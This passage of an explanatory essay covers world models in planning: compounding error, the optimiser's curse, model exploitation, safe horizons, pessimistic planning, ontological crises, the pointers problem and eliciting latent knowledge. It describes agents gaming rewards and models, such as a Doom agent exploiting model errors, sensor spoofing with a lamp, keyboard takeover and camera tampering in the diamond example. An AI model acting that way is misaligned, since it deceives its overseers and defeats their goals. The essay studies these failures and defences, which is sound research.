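| 50 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 46.6 |
| No limit | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

Shortening the rollout replaces the world model's error with the evaluator's. With a value function that is off by 11, predicting only five steps reduces the total error from about 50 to 15. With the value function that outputs 40, the estimate gets worse. A separately learned value function can therefore replace a poor long-range predictor, but only if it is more accurate. It is often more accurate in situations the agent has met many times, because it can learn from rewards the agent actually received.

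A rollout is still useful to an agent with a good value function, because a value function describes what happens under one policy and one set of rewards. Predicting a few steps lets the planner consider actions that this policy wouldn't take. And if pumps begin to fail more often, the figure of 90 becomes wrong even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### Falling back on habits

Animals seem to make a similar trade-off. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes two brain systems. The first, which the paper associates with the prefrontal cortex, predicts what each sequence of actions would lead to. The second, which it associates with the dorsolateral striatum, produces habits. It stores how good each action has proved, but not what the action leads to.

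The evidence includes experiments with rats that press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenters make the pellets unattractive, for instance by pairing them with illness, and then test whether the rats still press when no pellets arrive. Rats press less after moderate training, but after long training they keep pressing for food they no longer want. However, rats that have learned two actions for two different foods adjust even after long training.

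Daw and colleagues propose that the system with the less uncertain estimate of an action's value controls that action. In their simulations, each step of search added some noise to the predicted values. Stored values had almost none of this noise but took more experience to learn, so the predicted values were less uncertain early in training. After long training, stored values controlled the lever press, which is further from the food, while prediction still controlled the magazine entry. The noise per step is an assumption, meant to represent a search that skips some branches, and the simulations match the rats' behavior only qualitatively.

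By this account, an agent shouldn't fall back on habit merely because its model is uncertain. In a new situation, the stored value that habit relies on is usually less reliable than the model, because it takes more experience to learn. Habit works better than planning in familiar tasks where the reward is many steps away.

### How far current models reach

Zidan and colleagues list compounding error among the field's persistent challenges in 2026. How far ahead today's world models can predict depends on the task and how much error it can tolerate, so no single number of steps would describe them. The simulation lemma converts that tolerance into a limit on error per step. At DreamerV3's horizon of about 333 steps, guaranteeing that value estimates are off by no more than 10% of the maximum possible value would require a model to assign at most about 1/3,000 of its probability to the wrong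 outcomes at each step.

Accuracy also depends on what each step reveals. The text-game model of Gao and colleagues was right 99.7% of the time when a step revealed nothing new, but only 26% of the time when it revealed new objects. If its errors are independent, it would predict every step of a full 40-step game correctly 89% of the time when no step reveals anything new. Opening one cabinet with new objects inside would lower this to 23%, and opening two would lower it to 6%.

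A wrong guess about what a cabinet holds isn't always an error in the lemma's sense. If a cabinet holds a plate a quarter of the time and the model assigns that probability, the model has made no such error. The planner can then run a separate rollout for each likely set of contents, which multiplies the computation with every unopened cabinet, or it can stop the plan at the cabinet door and resume planning once the agent has looked inside.

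## When planning seeks out the world model's mistakes

A planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted score. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the world model overrates it, so the planner chooses overrated plans more often than it should. The agent then does worse than the model's average error would suggest. Researchers call this reliance on the model's false predictions "model exploitation". It differs from optimism bias, in which the model's probabilities are right but the planner assumes good luck.

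### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a delivery van can take any of ten routes, each of which takes 60 minutes. The world model's estimates are right on average, but each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The planner picks the route with the shortest estimate. That estimate averages 52.3 minutes, but the drive takes 60. With 100 routes the shortest estimate averages 47.5 minutes, and with 1,000 it averages 43.8. A test on randomly chosen routes would show no bias.

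James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and the best option is worth at least as much as the winner. The winner is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose average overestimate is zero.

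The curse weakens when the options really differ. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of the noise apart. The decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.85 when all three are equal. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.)

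So far the van has lost no time, because its routes were equally good. It loses time if the model is less accurate on the worse routes. Suppose that ten familiar routes take 60 minutes and the model estimates them to within about 1 minute, while ten unfamiliar routes take 65 minutes and the model estimates them to within about 5. An unfamiliar route then has the shortest estimate about six times in ten. With 100 routes of each kind, this happens more than 99% of the time, so a more thorough search makes the van slower.

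Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by combining it with what was known beforehand. Suppose unfamiliar routes take 65 minutes on average, their true times vary by about 5 minutes, and the estimates are off by about 5 minutes. An estimate of 55 minutes should then be adjusted to 60. Ben-Haim asks where the required probabilities would come from, which is harder to answer for a robot that compares thousands of movements nobody has tried.

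An error that affects every plan equally does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. For example, a model that underestimates every route by 10 minutes still puts the routes in the right order if it has no other errors. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) therefore subtracts the error that all actions share before it measures how much a world model can distort a planner's choices. To decide whether to trust a model, it also considers how far the planner strays from the training data and how much improvement the model predicts.

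### An agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber used a scene from the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded games played with random actions and used them to train a world model to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player dies. They then trained an agent entirely inside the world model.

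In early trials, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. The agent also received the model's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find moves that caused the model to make errors.

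To make cheating harder, they adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program draws the next frame from the predicted possibilities. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
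| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agent with the best score in the learned game did slightly worse than chance. The agent's exploitation of the model's errors explains only part of this result. In a longer version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.10 the model's monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so the learned game contains nothing to dodge.

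A higher temperature brings the fireballs back. It also makes tricks unreliable, because a move that depends on one exact next frame will often fail when that frame varies. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the agent did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the agent learned less, although it also took fewer risks.

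Temperatures above 1 make the forecasts more random than the model's own estimate, so here deliberately distorted forecasts produced a better agent. But the researchers could not tell from the scores in the learned game that 1.15 was the best setting. They could identify it only by playing the real game, which training inside a model is supposed to avoid. The results also varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 at that setting.

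### Searching harder

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how exploitation grows as a planner searches longer. Their simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The planner starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the predicted result closer to a target. The researchers stopped this search at several points, ran the plans from 720 saved situations, and measured the error, the squared distance between the target and the state the robot reached.

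The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 adjustments but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error fell throughout, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Starting the search from five times as many random plans didn't help either, as the robot completed 70% of its tasks, compared with 72% before.

In another test, the researchers took eight plans from each of three sources in 300 situations and used the same world model to choose among them.

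| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | Average over-optimism | Real error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Network trained to propose plans for a given goal | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model ranked recorded actions fairly well but ranked the results of a long search no better than chance. A test on recorded actions alone would have measured only about a ninth of the over-optimism that the planner encountered. Yet choosing among recorded actions led to the worst outcomes. The researchers had matched those actions to the robot's starting position and not to its goal, so even accurate scores were of little use without a good plan to choose.

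Some of the mistakes were easy to recognise. The planner sets intermediate targets for the robot, and a decoder showed that some of these were inside the maze's walls. In tasks where the robot succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, 2.3% of the targets in failed runs were inside walls, compared with 0.9% in successful runs.

Longer or more precise search doesn't always make exploitation worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners on a simulated navigation task. All of them overestimated their scores by about 2 points, and adding a gradient-based optimiser to random sampling didn't noticeably widen the gap. The paper attributes the optimism to the value function, which was probably the main source of the error because training had deliberately biased it toward better outcomes.

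### Reversed rankings

These experiments concern particular models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether any imperfect model can avoid the problem. Let T be the true transition probabilities and T′ the world model's, and let J give the value of a policy under either one. The two are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

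In other words, π is better in the world and π′ is better in the model.

Suppose the pump that earns 1 a day has two settings. The low setting never damages it, while the high setting carries the 1% daily risk of permanent failure. Over a horizon of 101 days, the low setting is worth 101 and the high setting 50.5, but the world model swaps the two, so the planner picks the high setting.

The main theorem covers any two models that are non-trivial (each gives at least two policies different values) and non-equivalent (they don't rank all the policies in the same order). Such a pair is always exploitable if the set of policies contains some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's.

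The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, every small change that improves the policy in one model also improves it in the other. The paper proves that the two models must then rank all policies the same way, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so a pattern that holds in one small region holds everywhere.

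The result still holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies or to policies that almost always take the same action in each state. But the theorem doesn't show that the damage is large. The two policies in a reversed pair may differ in value by a millionth, too little for any owner to notice. The paper's examples show that the size of a model's error is a poor guide to the size of its reversals. At an effective horizon of 10, one model misplaced up to 81% of the probability for some action and reversed no pair by more than 0.66, while another misplaced at most 64% and reversed a pair by 4.35.

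### Comparison with reward hacking

The definition copies an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward function it was given but badly on the one its designer intended. Joar Skalse and colleagues called two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The theorem on reversed rankings also applies to reward functions.

Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, with a reward function that favours whatever the wrongly preferred policy does more often than the better one. For the pump, this function would reward the high setting and penalise the low one. An agent with this reward function and a perfect world model would also choose the high setting, so the choice alone wouldn't show whether an agent was wrong about breakdowns or had the wrong goal.

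The reverse isn't true, because some errors of preference have no counterpart among errors of prediction. Suppose the owner wants a robot to press the green button, but the reward function rewards pressing the red one, whatever happens afterwards. The reward is hackable, yet no false prediction could lead a robot with the right reward function to make the same mistake, because its score doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

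Reward functions and world models also differ when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. For almost any such list, some imperfect reward function never reverses the ranking of two policies. The paper found no matching guarantee for world models and gives a counterexample with three policies, though it is harmless in practice because every possible world model ranks those three correctly. It is still unknown which tasks and lists allow an imperfect but unexploitable world model.

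### The safe horizon

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, the paper also defines a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if the gap exceeds ε both in the world and in the model. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. No reversal above the tolerance can occur if the effective horizon is at most

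H = ( 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2

This follows from the tight version of the simulation lemma. With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so a model error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. The pump shows why the limit can't be any longer. At a horizon of 11 days, the two settings are worth 11 and 10, so the gap already equals the tolerance.

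A model that is 100 times more accurate therefore allows a horizon only about nine times as long, partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the total reward grows with the horizon. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the highest possible value, the same two models allow horizons of 12 and 1,112 steps.

DreamerV3 has an effective horizon of about 333 steps, so a tolerance of 1 would require its model to misplace no more than about 1/110,000 of the probability anywhere. DreamerV3 performs well without this guarantee, which suggests that the worst-case formula is very pessimistic.

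The formula also applies only to worlds with a finite number of states and actions in which the agent sees the whole state. It depends on the largest error for any state and action, including those missing from the data, where exploitation is most likely and nobody can measure the error. Even within the limit, "safe" is too strong a word, because value errors of up to ε can still lead the planner to choose a plan worth 2ε less than the best one.

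### Pessimistic planning

One defence is to use several world models. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes a planner that scores each plan under several plausible models and averages the scores. A common way to get such models is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where there is less data.

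Suppose five networks predict that an unfamiliar route will take 40, 62, 66, 64 and 63 minutes, and all five predict 60 for a familiar one. The unfamiliar route actually takes 65. A planner using only the first network would expect to save 20 minutes by taking it. The ensemble's average of 59 is much closer to the true time but still below 60, so the van takes the wrong route anyway.

The planner can avoid this by penalising disagreement among the five predictions, which have a standard deviation of 9.6 minutes. If it adds half of that to the average, the unfamiliar route counts as 63.8 minutes and the van stays on the familiar one. If it adds only a tenth, the unfamiliar route counts as just under 60 minutes and the planner still chooses it.

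MOPO, a method from 2020, builds such a penalty into the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about the step, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. MOReL, from the same year, instead ends the imagined plan in a state with a very low reward if the uncertainty about a step exceeds a cutoff. Both methods are meant for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't correct the model by trying things out.

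These defences have drawbacks besides the computing time they need. Networks trained on the same recordings can share a mistake, in which case their predictions agree and the penalty stays small. If none of the recordings includes a closed bridge, all five networks may confidently predict that the van can cross one. A high λ also rules out good plans merely because they are unfamiliar.

An agent may never find out that its world model underrates an action. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) analyses an agent whose model wrongly gives an action no chance of success. If the action really works 90% of the time, a planner that imagines three attempts would choose it 99.9% of the time with a correct model, but never with the wrong one. The agent's experience is then the same as if the action were useless. Unlike an overrated plan, whose disappointing result can correct the model, an underrated plan produces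 no data. Pessimism increases the number of underrated plans.

Another defence is to stay close to familiar actions. Liu and colleagues train a network on recorded movements to propose plans for reaching a given goal, and use the world model only to choose among the proposals. An optional short search can improve the proposals, with a penalty that grows as a plan moves away from the original. Without any search, choosing among 100 proposals reduced the real error to 20.2, lower than any amount of gradient search had achieved. The share of intermediate targets inside walls fell from 2.31% to 0.31%. The method needs recordings that contain useful pieces of a solution, and a planner confined to those pieces may miss a much better plan that nobody has recorded.

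MOPO subtracts its penalty from the reward, although the penalty reflects a lack of data rather than the owner's preferences. As with a shortened planning horizon, a program that stores the penalty separately can reduce it as data comes in without changing those preferences.

### What a separate evaluator adds

A separate evaluator doesn't prevent model exploitation. In the learned version of Doom, the score correctly counted how long the player survived, but the world model wrongly predicted that the fireball would vanish. Any evaluator that valued survival would have rewarded the same trick.

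The planner can also exploit the evaluator's errors. A reward model trained on human judgements overrates some plans, and the planner favours those. Suppose the van's owner trains a reward model to convert comfort and fuel use into minutes, and its errors also have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If these errors are independent of the world model's, the combined error has a standard deviation of about 7.1 minutes. With ten equally good routes, the winner then looks 10.9 minutes better than it is, instead of 7.7. A single network that did both jobs could make both kinds of error, so separating the two models neither creates nor reduces the problem.

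Separating prediction from evaluation helps people find the cause of a failure. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, divides a system into six stages, from collecting data to learning from feedback. It treats prediction and evaluation as different stages to distinguish "incorrect futures from unsafe selection". In its example, a robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle and loses track of where it is. The world model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may not be able to stop in time. As with the car's forecast of the cyclist, an engineer can check the predicted path against later camera images.

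The survey also lists deliberate attacks at each stage. For example, it classifies BadDreamer as an attack on data and observations, and AdvDO as an attack on evaluation and planning. Knowing which stage failed matters here too, because retraining the evaluator won't repair a world model that learned from corrupted recordings.

The difference between recorded and searched plans showed that an ordinary accuracy test isn't enough to catch exploitation. Engineers have to test the forecasts for plans the planner chose, which Yu and colleagues found almost nobody does. If a factual world model predicts that a fireball will vanish and it hits the player instead, that one hit is enough to expose the error.

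This advantage shrinks if the evaluator uses the world model's latent state. Wang and colleagues warn that when one system predicts both the future and its score, shared representations and data can make both predictions fail together. The maze robot's evaluator measures distance to the target in the world model's latent space, and the researchers measured the real error in the same space. If the image encoder leaves out a low step in the floor, the planner won't avoid it, the evaluator won't penalise it, and comparing the prediction with the result may not reveal the omission. An independent check, such as a separate sensor or a person watching the robot, could detect the step.

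## Whether preferences keep their meaning when the world model is wrong or changes

The maze robot's evaluator measured distances in the world model's latent space. Any separate evaluator needs a description of the predicted future as input, and the world model supplies it. If engineers replace the world model, the unchanged evaluator may start to score something else.

### What the evaluator reads

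Suppose an agent controls the heating in a nursery, and the parents want the room warm. The evaluator's input could be the predicted thermometer reading, the world model's latent state, or a sentence such as "the nursery is warm".

The thermometer reading means the same thing after the model is retrained, because the sensor hasn't changed. If the model predicts readings badly, engineers can find out by comparing its predictions with later readings. But the parents want a warm room, not a high reading, and a more accurate model makes the agent more likely to discover that putting a lamp next to the thermometer costs less than heating the room, and to do that instead.

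A latent state can represent the temperature of the room itself, inferred from the thermometer, the windows and the time of day. However, nothing fixes which of its numbers does so. Suppose the latent state z has two numbers, the first for warmth and the second for brightness, and the evaluator multiplies them by the weights w = (1, 0). If engineers retrain the model from a new random start, the two numbers may come out in the opposite order. The new model predicts just as well, but the old evaluator now rewards a bright room. In general, if retraining turns z into Mz, where M is an invertible matrix, the score stays the same only if somebody also changes the weights:

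w · z = (wM⁻¹) · (Mz)

Retraining usually also changes what information the latent state contains, and in that case no matrix can restore the old meaning. A poor model may never have represented the temperature at all, in which case the evaluator cannot use it.

One advantage of the ordinary-language questions in Scientist AI is that words keep their meaning when the world model changes. But someone has to connect each new model to the words, and the evaluator can't score anything the descriptions leave out.

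| Input to the evaluator | If the world model is poor | If engineers retrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted observations | Wrong scores, which later readings can expose | Same meaning, but a better model finds more ways to fool the sensor |
| Latent states | The quantity that matters may be missing | The same numbers may stand for something else |
| Descriptions in words | False descriptions, which people can check | Same meaning, but the translation may need retraining |

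In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) added a translator to DreamerV3 that turns a sequence of latent states into a short description in words. The translator learns from a narrator, a set of rules that describes what happened using the simulator's true state. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the translations stayed accurate throughout training while the latent representation kept changing, because the translator trained alongside the world model.

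The researchers then used the translations as an evaluator. They trained a world model on 50,000 random steps among coloured objects, without any rewards, and froze it. For a goal such as "go to the red key", the agent received a reward of 1 at the first imagined state whose translation contained that phrase. After 100 updates, the resulting policy succeeded every time in the real environment for all four goals they tried. Policies trained with true reward labels or with a cruder way of rewarding translations did equally well, so the test was too easy to separate the methods.

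An agent like this can pursue only goals that the narrator can describe. When a translated plan differs from what happens, Barker and Leonetti also can't tell whether the world model or the translator made the mistake. That weakens one of the main arguments for a separate evaluator, that it lets engineers locate an error.

### Ontological crises

A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what an agent should do when it adopts a new ontology but its utility function still refers to the old one. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the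 model.

His solution is to translate each new state into old ones. A map φ gives, for every new state, a probability for each old state, and the new utility is the average of the old utilities:

U′(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

To find φ, the program also needs a map in the other direction. If it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when it starts from an old state, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence and searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the total.

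Suppose the nursery agent's old model has two states, cold with a utility of 0 and warm with a utility of 1. Switching the heater on makes the room warm at the next step, switching it off makes it cold, and the thermometer shows which it is. The new model also includes the air, which is fresh or stale with equal probability at each step, depending on the wind. The best map is:

| New state | Probability of old "cold" | Probability of old "warm" | New utility |
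|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, fresh air | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold, stale air | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, fresh air | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm, stale air | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the other direction, old "warm" becomes warm with fresh air or warm with stale air, with probability 0.5 each, and "cold" splits the same way. For example, if the heater is switched on in a cold room with stale air, the new model predicts a warm room, with fresh and stale air equally likely. Mapping the starting state to old "cold", using the old model to predict "warm", and mapping back gives the same two states with the same probabilities. Every other comparison also matches, so the total mismatch is 0. No other φ gives a mismatch of 0, because the thermometer readings alone determine φ.

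Even when the translation from the old model to the new one is perfect, the agent values a warm, stale nursery as highly as a warm, fresh one. The parents never expressed a preference about the air because the old model couldn't describe it. If the agent later learns that it can save fuel by sealing the vents, nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. The method preserves the old distinctions, but somebody still has to decide whether new ones, such as the freshness of the air, matter.

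De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then learns it has five. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other place got 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the third place from the left, the same map would have given the fourth place a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5, and it is harder to say whether that result is right or wrong.

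De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires both models to have the same sensors and actions. An agent can avoid the crisis if its utility function refers only to its observations, but this would bring back the delusion box problem, and de Blanc rejects the option. An agent could also keep its old ontology and describe new discoveries in the old terms. Its utility function would then remain well defined, though the states it refers to might no longer match what the programmer had in mind.

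### The pointers problem

In the nursery, the old variable at least had a clear counterpart in the new model. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend on variables in people's own models of the world. People care about friends, trees and the happiness of strangers, none of which they observe directly. They want these things to actually be well, not just to believe that they are. To help, an agent has to find what each variable "points to" in the world or in its own model.

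A person may value something that has no counterpart in the agent's world model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If the agent adopts the person's model, it can work out which actions make ghosts happy, but it will predict badly wherever that model is wrong. If it keeps its own model, which has no ghosts, the utility function lacks one of its inputs. The agent could instead try to maximise the person's belief that the ghosts are happy, but then it could succeed by faking evidence.

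A variable can also be missing because the agent's model is poor. The first nursery model had no variable for stale air, although stale air is real. An agent that treated every missing variable as a superstition would dismiss the concerns it understands least. This risk is greatest for a model trained only for planning, which may drop anything that didn't affect past rewards.

The problem remains when an agent asks people for their preferences. Wentworth imagines an agent that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds there is a genocide in a distant country, but people notice it only when the pictures include news reports of it. The agent may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. If it asks people to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the results with their own world models, which a premodern person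 could not have done for genetic engineering plans.

### Joining a world model and a language model

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, proposed a scheme that would connect human concepts to the world model during training, and then examined its faults. A world model and a language model share one latent space. One encoder turns camera images into a latent state, another turns sentences into the same kind of state, and decoders work in the opposite direction. Training covers several tasks:

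image → latent state → image

sentence → latent state → sentence

image → latent state → sentence

The last task needs scenes with descriptions, but the others can use plain video and text. The two models share associations between words and scenes but not their dynamics, because sentences follow each other in a text for different reasons than events follow each other in the world. To give the agent a goal, someone writes "the nursery is warm". The program encodes the sentence, and the agent chooses actions that should bring the world into a matching state. Steiner hoped to do the same with phrases such as "human values satisfied".

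Steven Byrnes asked why Steiner called this "two linked models" and not one. He said a brain has one world model interlinked with speech, vision and action. Steiner replied that he went back and forth on this. If there are several models, it is because different tasks use different subsets of the parts, and training on several tasks trains those subsets together. The subsets overlap, so the number of models depends on where someone draws the boundaries. That number matters less for the evaluator than the fact that, in this design, training on images can shift the meaning of a sentence.

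Another reader objected that the agent would try to control the text channel. Somebody types the descriptions used in training, so the most accurate way to predict them is to model the keyboard. "The nursery is warm" could then come to mean that those words appear on the channel, and the agent could satisfy it by taking over the keyboard. The robot that learned to value its reward signal instead of delivered parcels had the same problem.

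Steiner called this a serious problem but thought that the tasks without paired descriptions would work against it, because they push the model to find patterns that language and the world have in common. For example, an agent that seizes the keyboard and does nothing else fits the sentence "The AI is just sitting there" much better than a sentence about human values. He conceded that with unlimited computing power the model would also learn from these tasks how the text reaches the agent. His reply is an argument about what training would favour, not an experimental result.

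Even without tampering, a search for the state that best matches a phrase can select one very unlike the examples that gave the phrase its meaning. Steiner compares this to an image classifier that recognises dogs by the texture of their fur. It works on ordinary photographs but fails on hairless dogs and on fur without a dog. A planner searching for the most doglike image might well choose a picture of fur with no dog in it.

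### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows that an evaluator trained on human judgements faces the same difficulty. Its example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The world model predicts what a camera will show after each plan, people judge the predicted videos, and an evaluator learns from their judgements. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the predicted videos of these plans look perfect.

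The world model must represent the tampering somewhere to predict such a video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the world model's internal state. People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, and at least two reporters would fit those answers. A direct translator translates what the model represents about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would say.

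The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. They differ when a plan fools people, which is when a correct answer matters most. Mistakes in the training data also make training favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 scenes, a perfect direct translator contradicts those 10 labels, while a perfect human simulator contradicts none.

Retraining the world model breaks the direct translator but not the human simulator. A direct translator might check, for instance, whether the model's 38th variable equals its 187th. If engineers change the model, those variables stand for something else and the translator outputs gibberish. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it keeps giving plausible answers. A reporter that works unchanged with every new world model is therefore suspicious. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising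 reporters that work with many different world models, but found that a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own world model looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried other remedies and found a counterexample to each. Penalising complex reporters fails if the world model describes single atoms, because a translation from atoms to diamonds may be more complicated than a model of a human viewer. Having a person plan the tampering and then label the result gives correct labels for more scenes, but only for tricks that people can think of. AI assistants could help people understand more, though perhaps not as much as the world model has learned. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has no variable for "diamond". *ARC's first technical report*, which announces this work, describes the core difficulty as learning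 to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

These counterexamples show that training could go wrong, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they find one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that still work when AI systems far exceed human abilities. If people can still detect a system's tricks, extra cameras and careful labelling may be enough.

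### Opening the wrong cupboard

An agent can infer preferences from people's actions instead of asking people what they want. This requires a model of what they believe, including their false beliefs.

Suppose the tea in a kitchen has always been in the left cupboard and the coffee in the right one, but this morning somebody swapped them. An agent sees a person open the left cupboard. Before seeing this, the agent thought the person was equally likely to want tea or coffee. 90% of the time, people open the cupboard that they believe contains what they want. If the agent assumes that the person knows about the swap, it concludes that the probability that they want coffee is 0.9.

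An agent that allows for false beliefs averages over what the person might believe:

P(want | action) ∝ P(want) × Σ P(belief) × P(action | want, belief)

If the person has a 20% chance of knowing about the swap, the two possibilities get these weights:

Wants coffee: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Wants tea: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

The same action now suggests tea. If the person has an even chance of knowing, opening the cupboard reveals nothing about what they want.

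Suppose the agent hasn't heard about the swap either. It believes that the left cupboard holds tea, so it correctly infers that the person wants tea, though it will fetch the coffee by mistake. If engineers correct its model of the kitchen but not its model of the person, it will know where everything is but wrongly infer that the person wants coffee. A more accurate world model can therefore make the inferred preferences less accurate.

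In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) therefore infer people's beliefs about the effects of their actions from their behaviour. The cupboard example shows why this is possible in principle. If the person has said they want tea, opening the left cupboard shows that they think it is there. What they do next also helps, since someone who wanted tea but finds coffee will close the door and try the other side.

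Without such clues, the same behaviour fits several explanations. The person may want coffee and know where it is, want tea and be mistaken, or dislike coffee and be bad at avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough. In the kitchen, the simplest explanation is that the person knows what is in the cupboard and wants it, which is wrong. The agent needs some assumptions about how people make mistakes, and it can't get all of them from behaviour.

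Wentworth adds that people's behaviour would not fully reveal their values even if they reasoned perfectly. Their actions depend on their estimates of what they care about, and they may care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

### Whether good models converge on familiar concepts

These problems would be much easier if accurate world models tended to contain the concepts people use. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that they do, because efficient concepts reflect patterns in the world more than the habits of whoever describes it. Wentworth gives the example of trees. They occur all over the Earth, and examining one provides information about others, so even an alien that wants to predict well has a reason to represent them.

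*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay from January 2023, bases a plan for safe AI on this hypothesis. If people could read an agent's world model, they could define goals in terms of the objects it represents instead of the agent's sensor readings. They could even discard the rest of the agent and train a new policy on the extracted model. The essay also argues that a capable agent's world model probably stores its concepts in a consistent format, because the planner and other parts of the agent all have to use it. People who worked out the format could then read the whole model at once.

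The essay also gives evidence against its own view. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model answered questions about the tower accordingly, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese also didn't carry over to particular cheeses. A model with one consistent store of facts would have passed both tests. The essay suggests that researchers had failed to see the unified world model, or that such a model appears only in more capable systems. The second suggestion is hard to test without building those systems.

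Barker and Leonetti's experiment offers some newer support. In one version, they blocked the translator's gradients so that language couldn't influence Dreamer's latent state, and the translations were about as good as before. A model trained without any words had therefore kept the information needed to describe its plans in human terms. But the translations described objects and actions in small simulated worlds, and a translator can extract a fact even if the model stores it in a very unfamiliar way. The training objective also matters, since plain MuZero's latent state didn't show the player's future position in Chaser, even though that is an ordinary concept.

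Christiano and colleagues are more doubtful, noting that researchers recognise some of the computations inside large language models but can't interpret many others. These models may use mostly human concepts that nobody has located yet, or some of their computation may have no short explanation. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches so messy that people wouldn't recognise the model's variables as concepts at all, and they think models could become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

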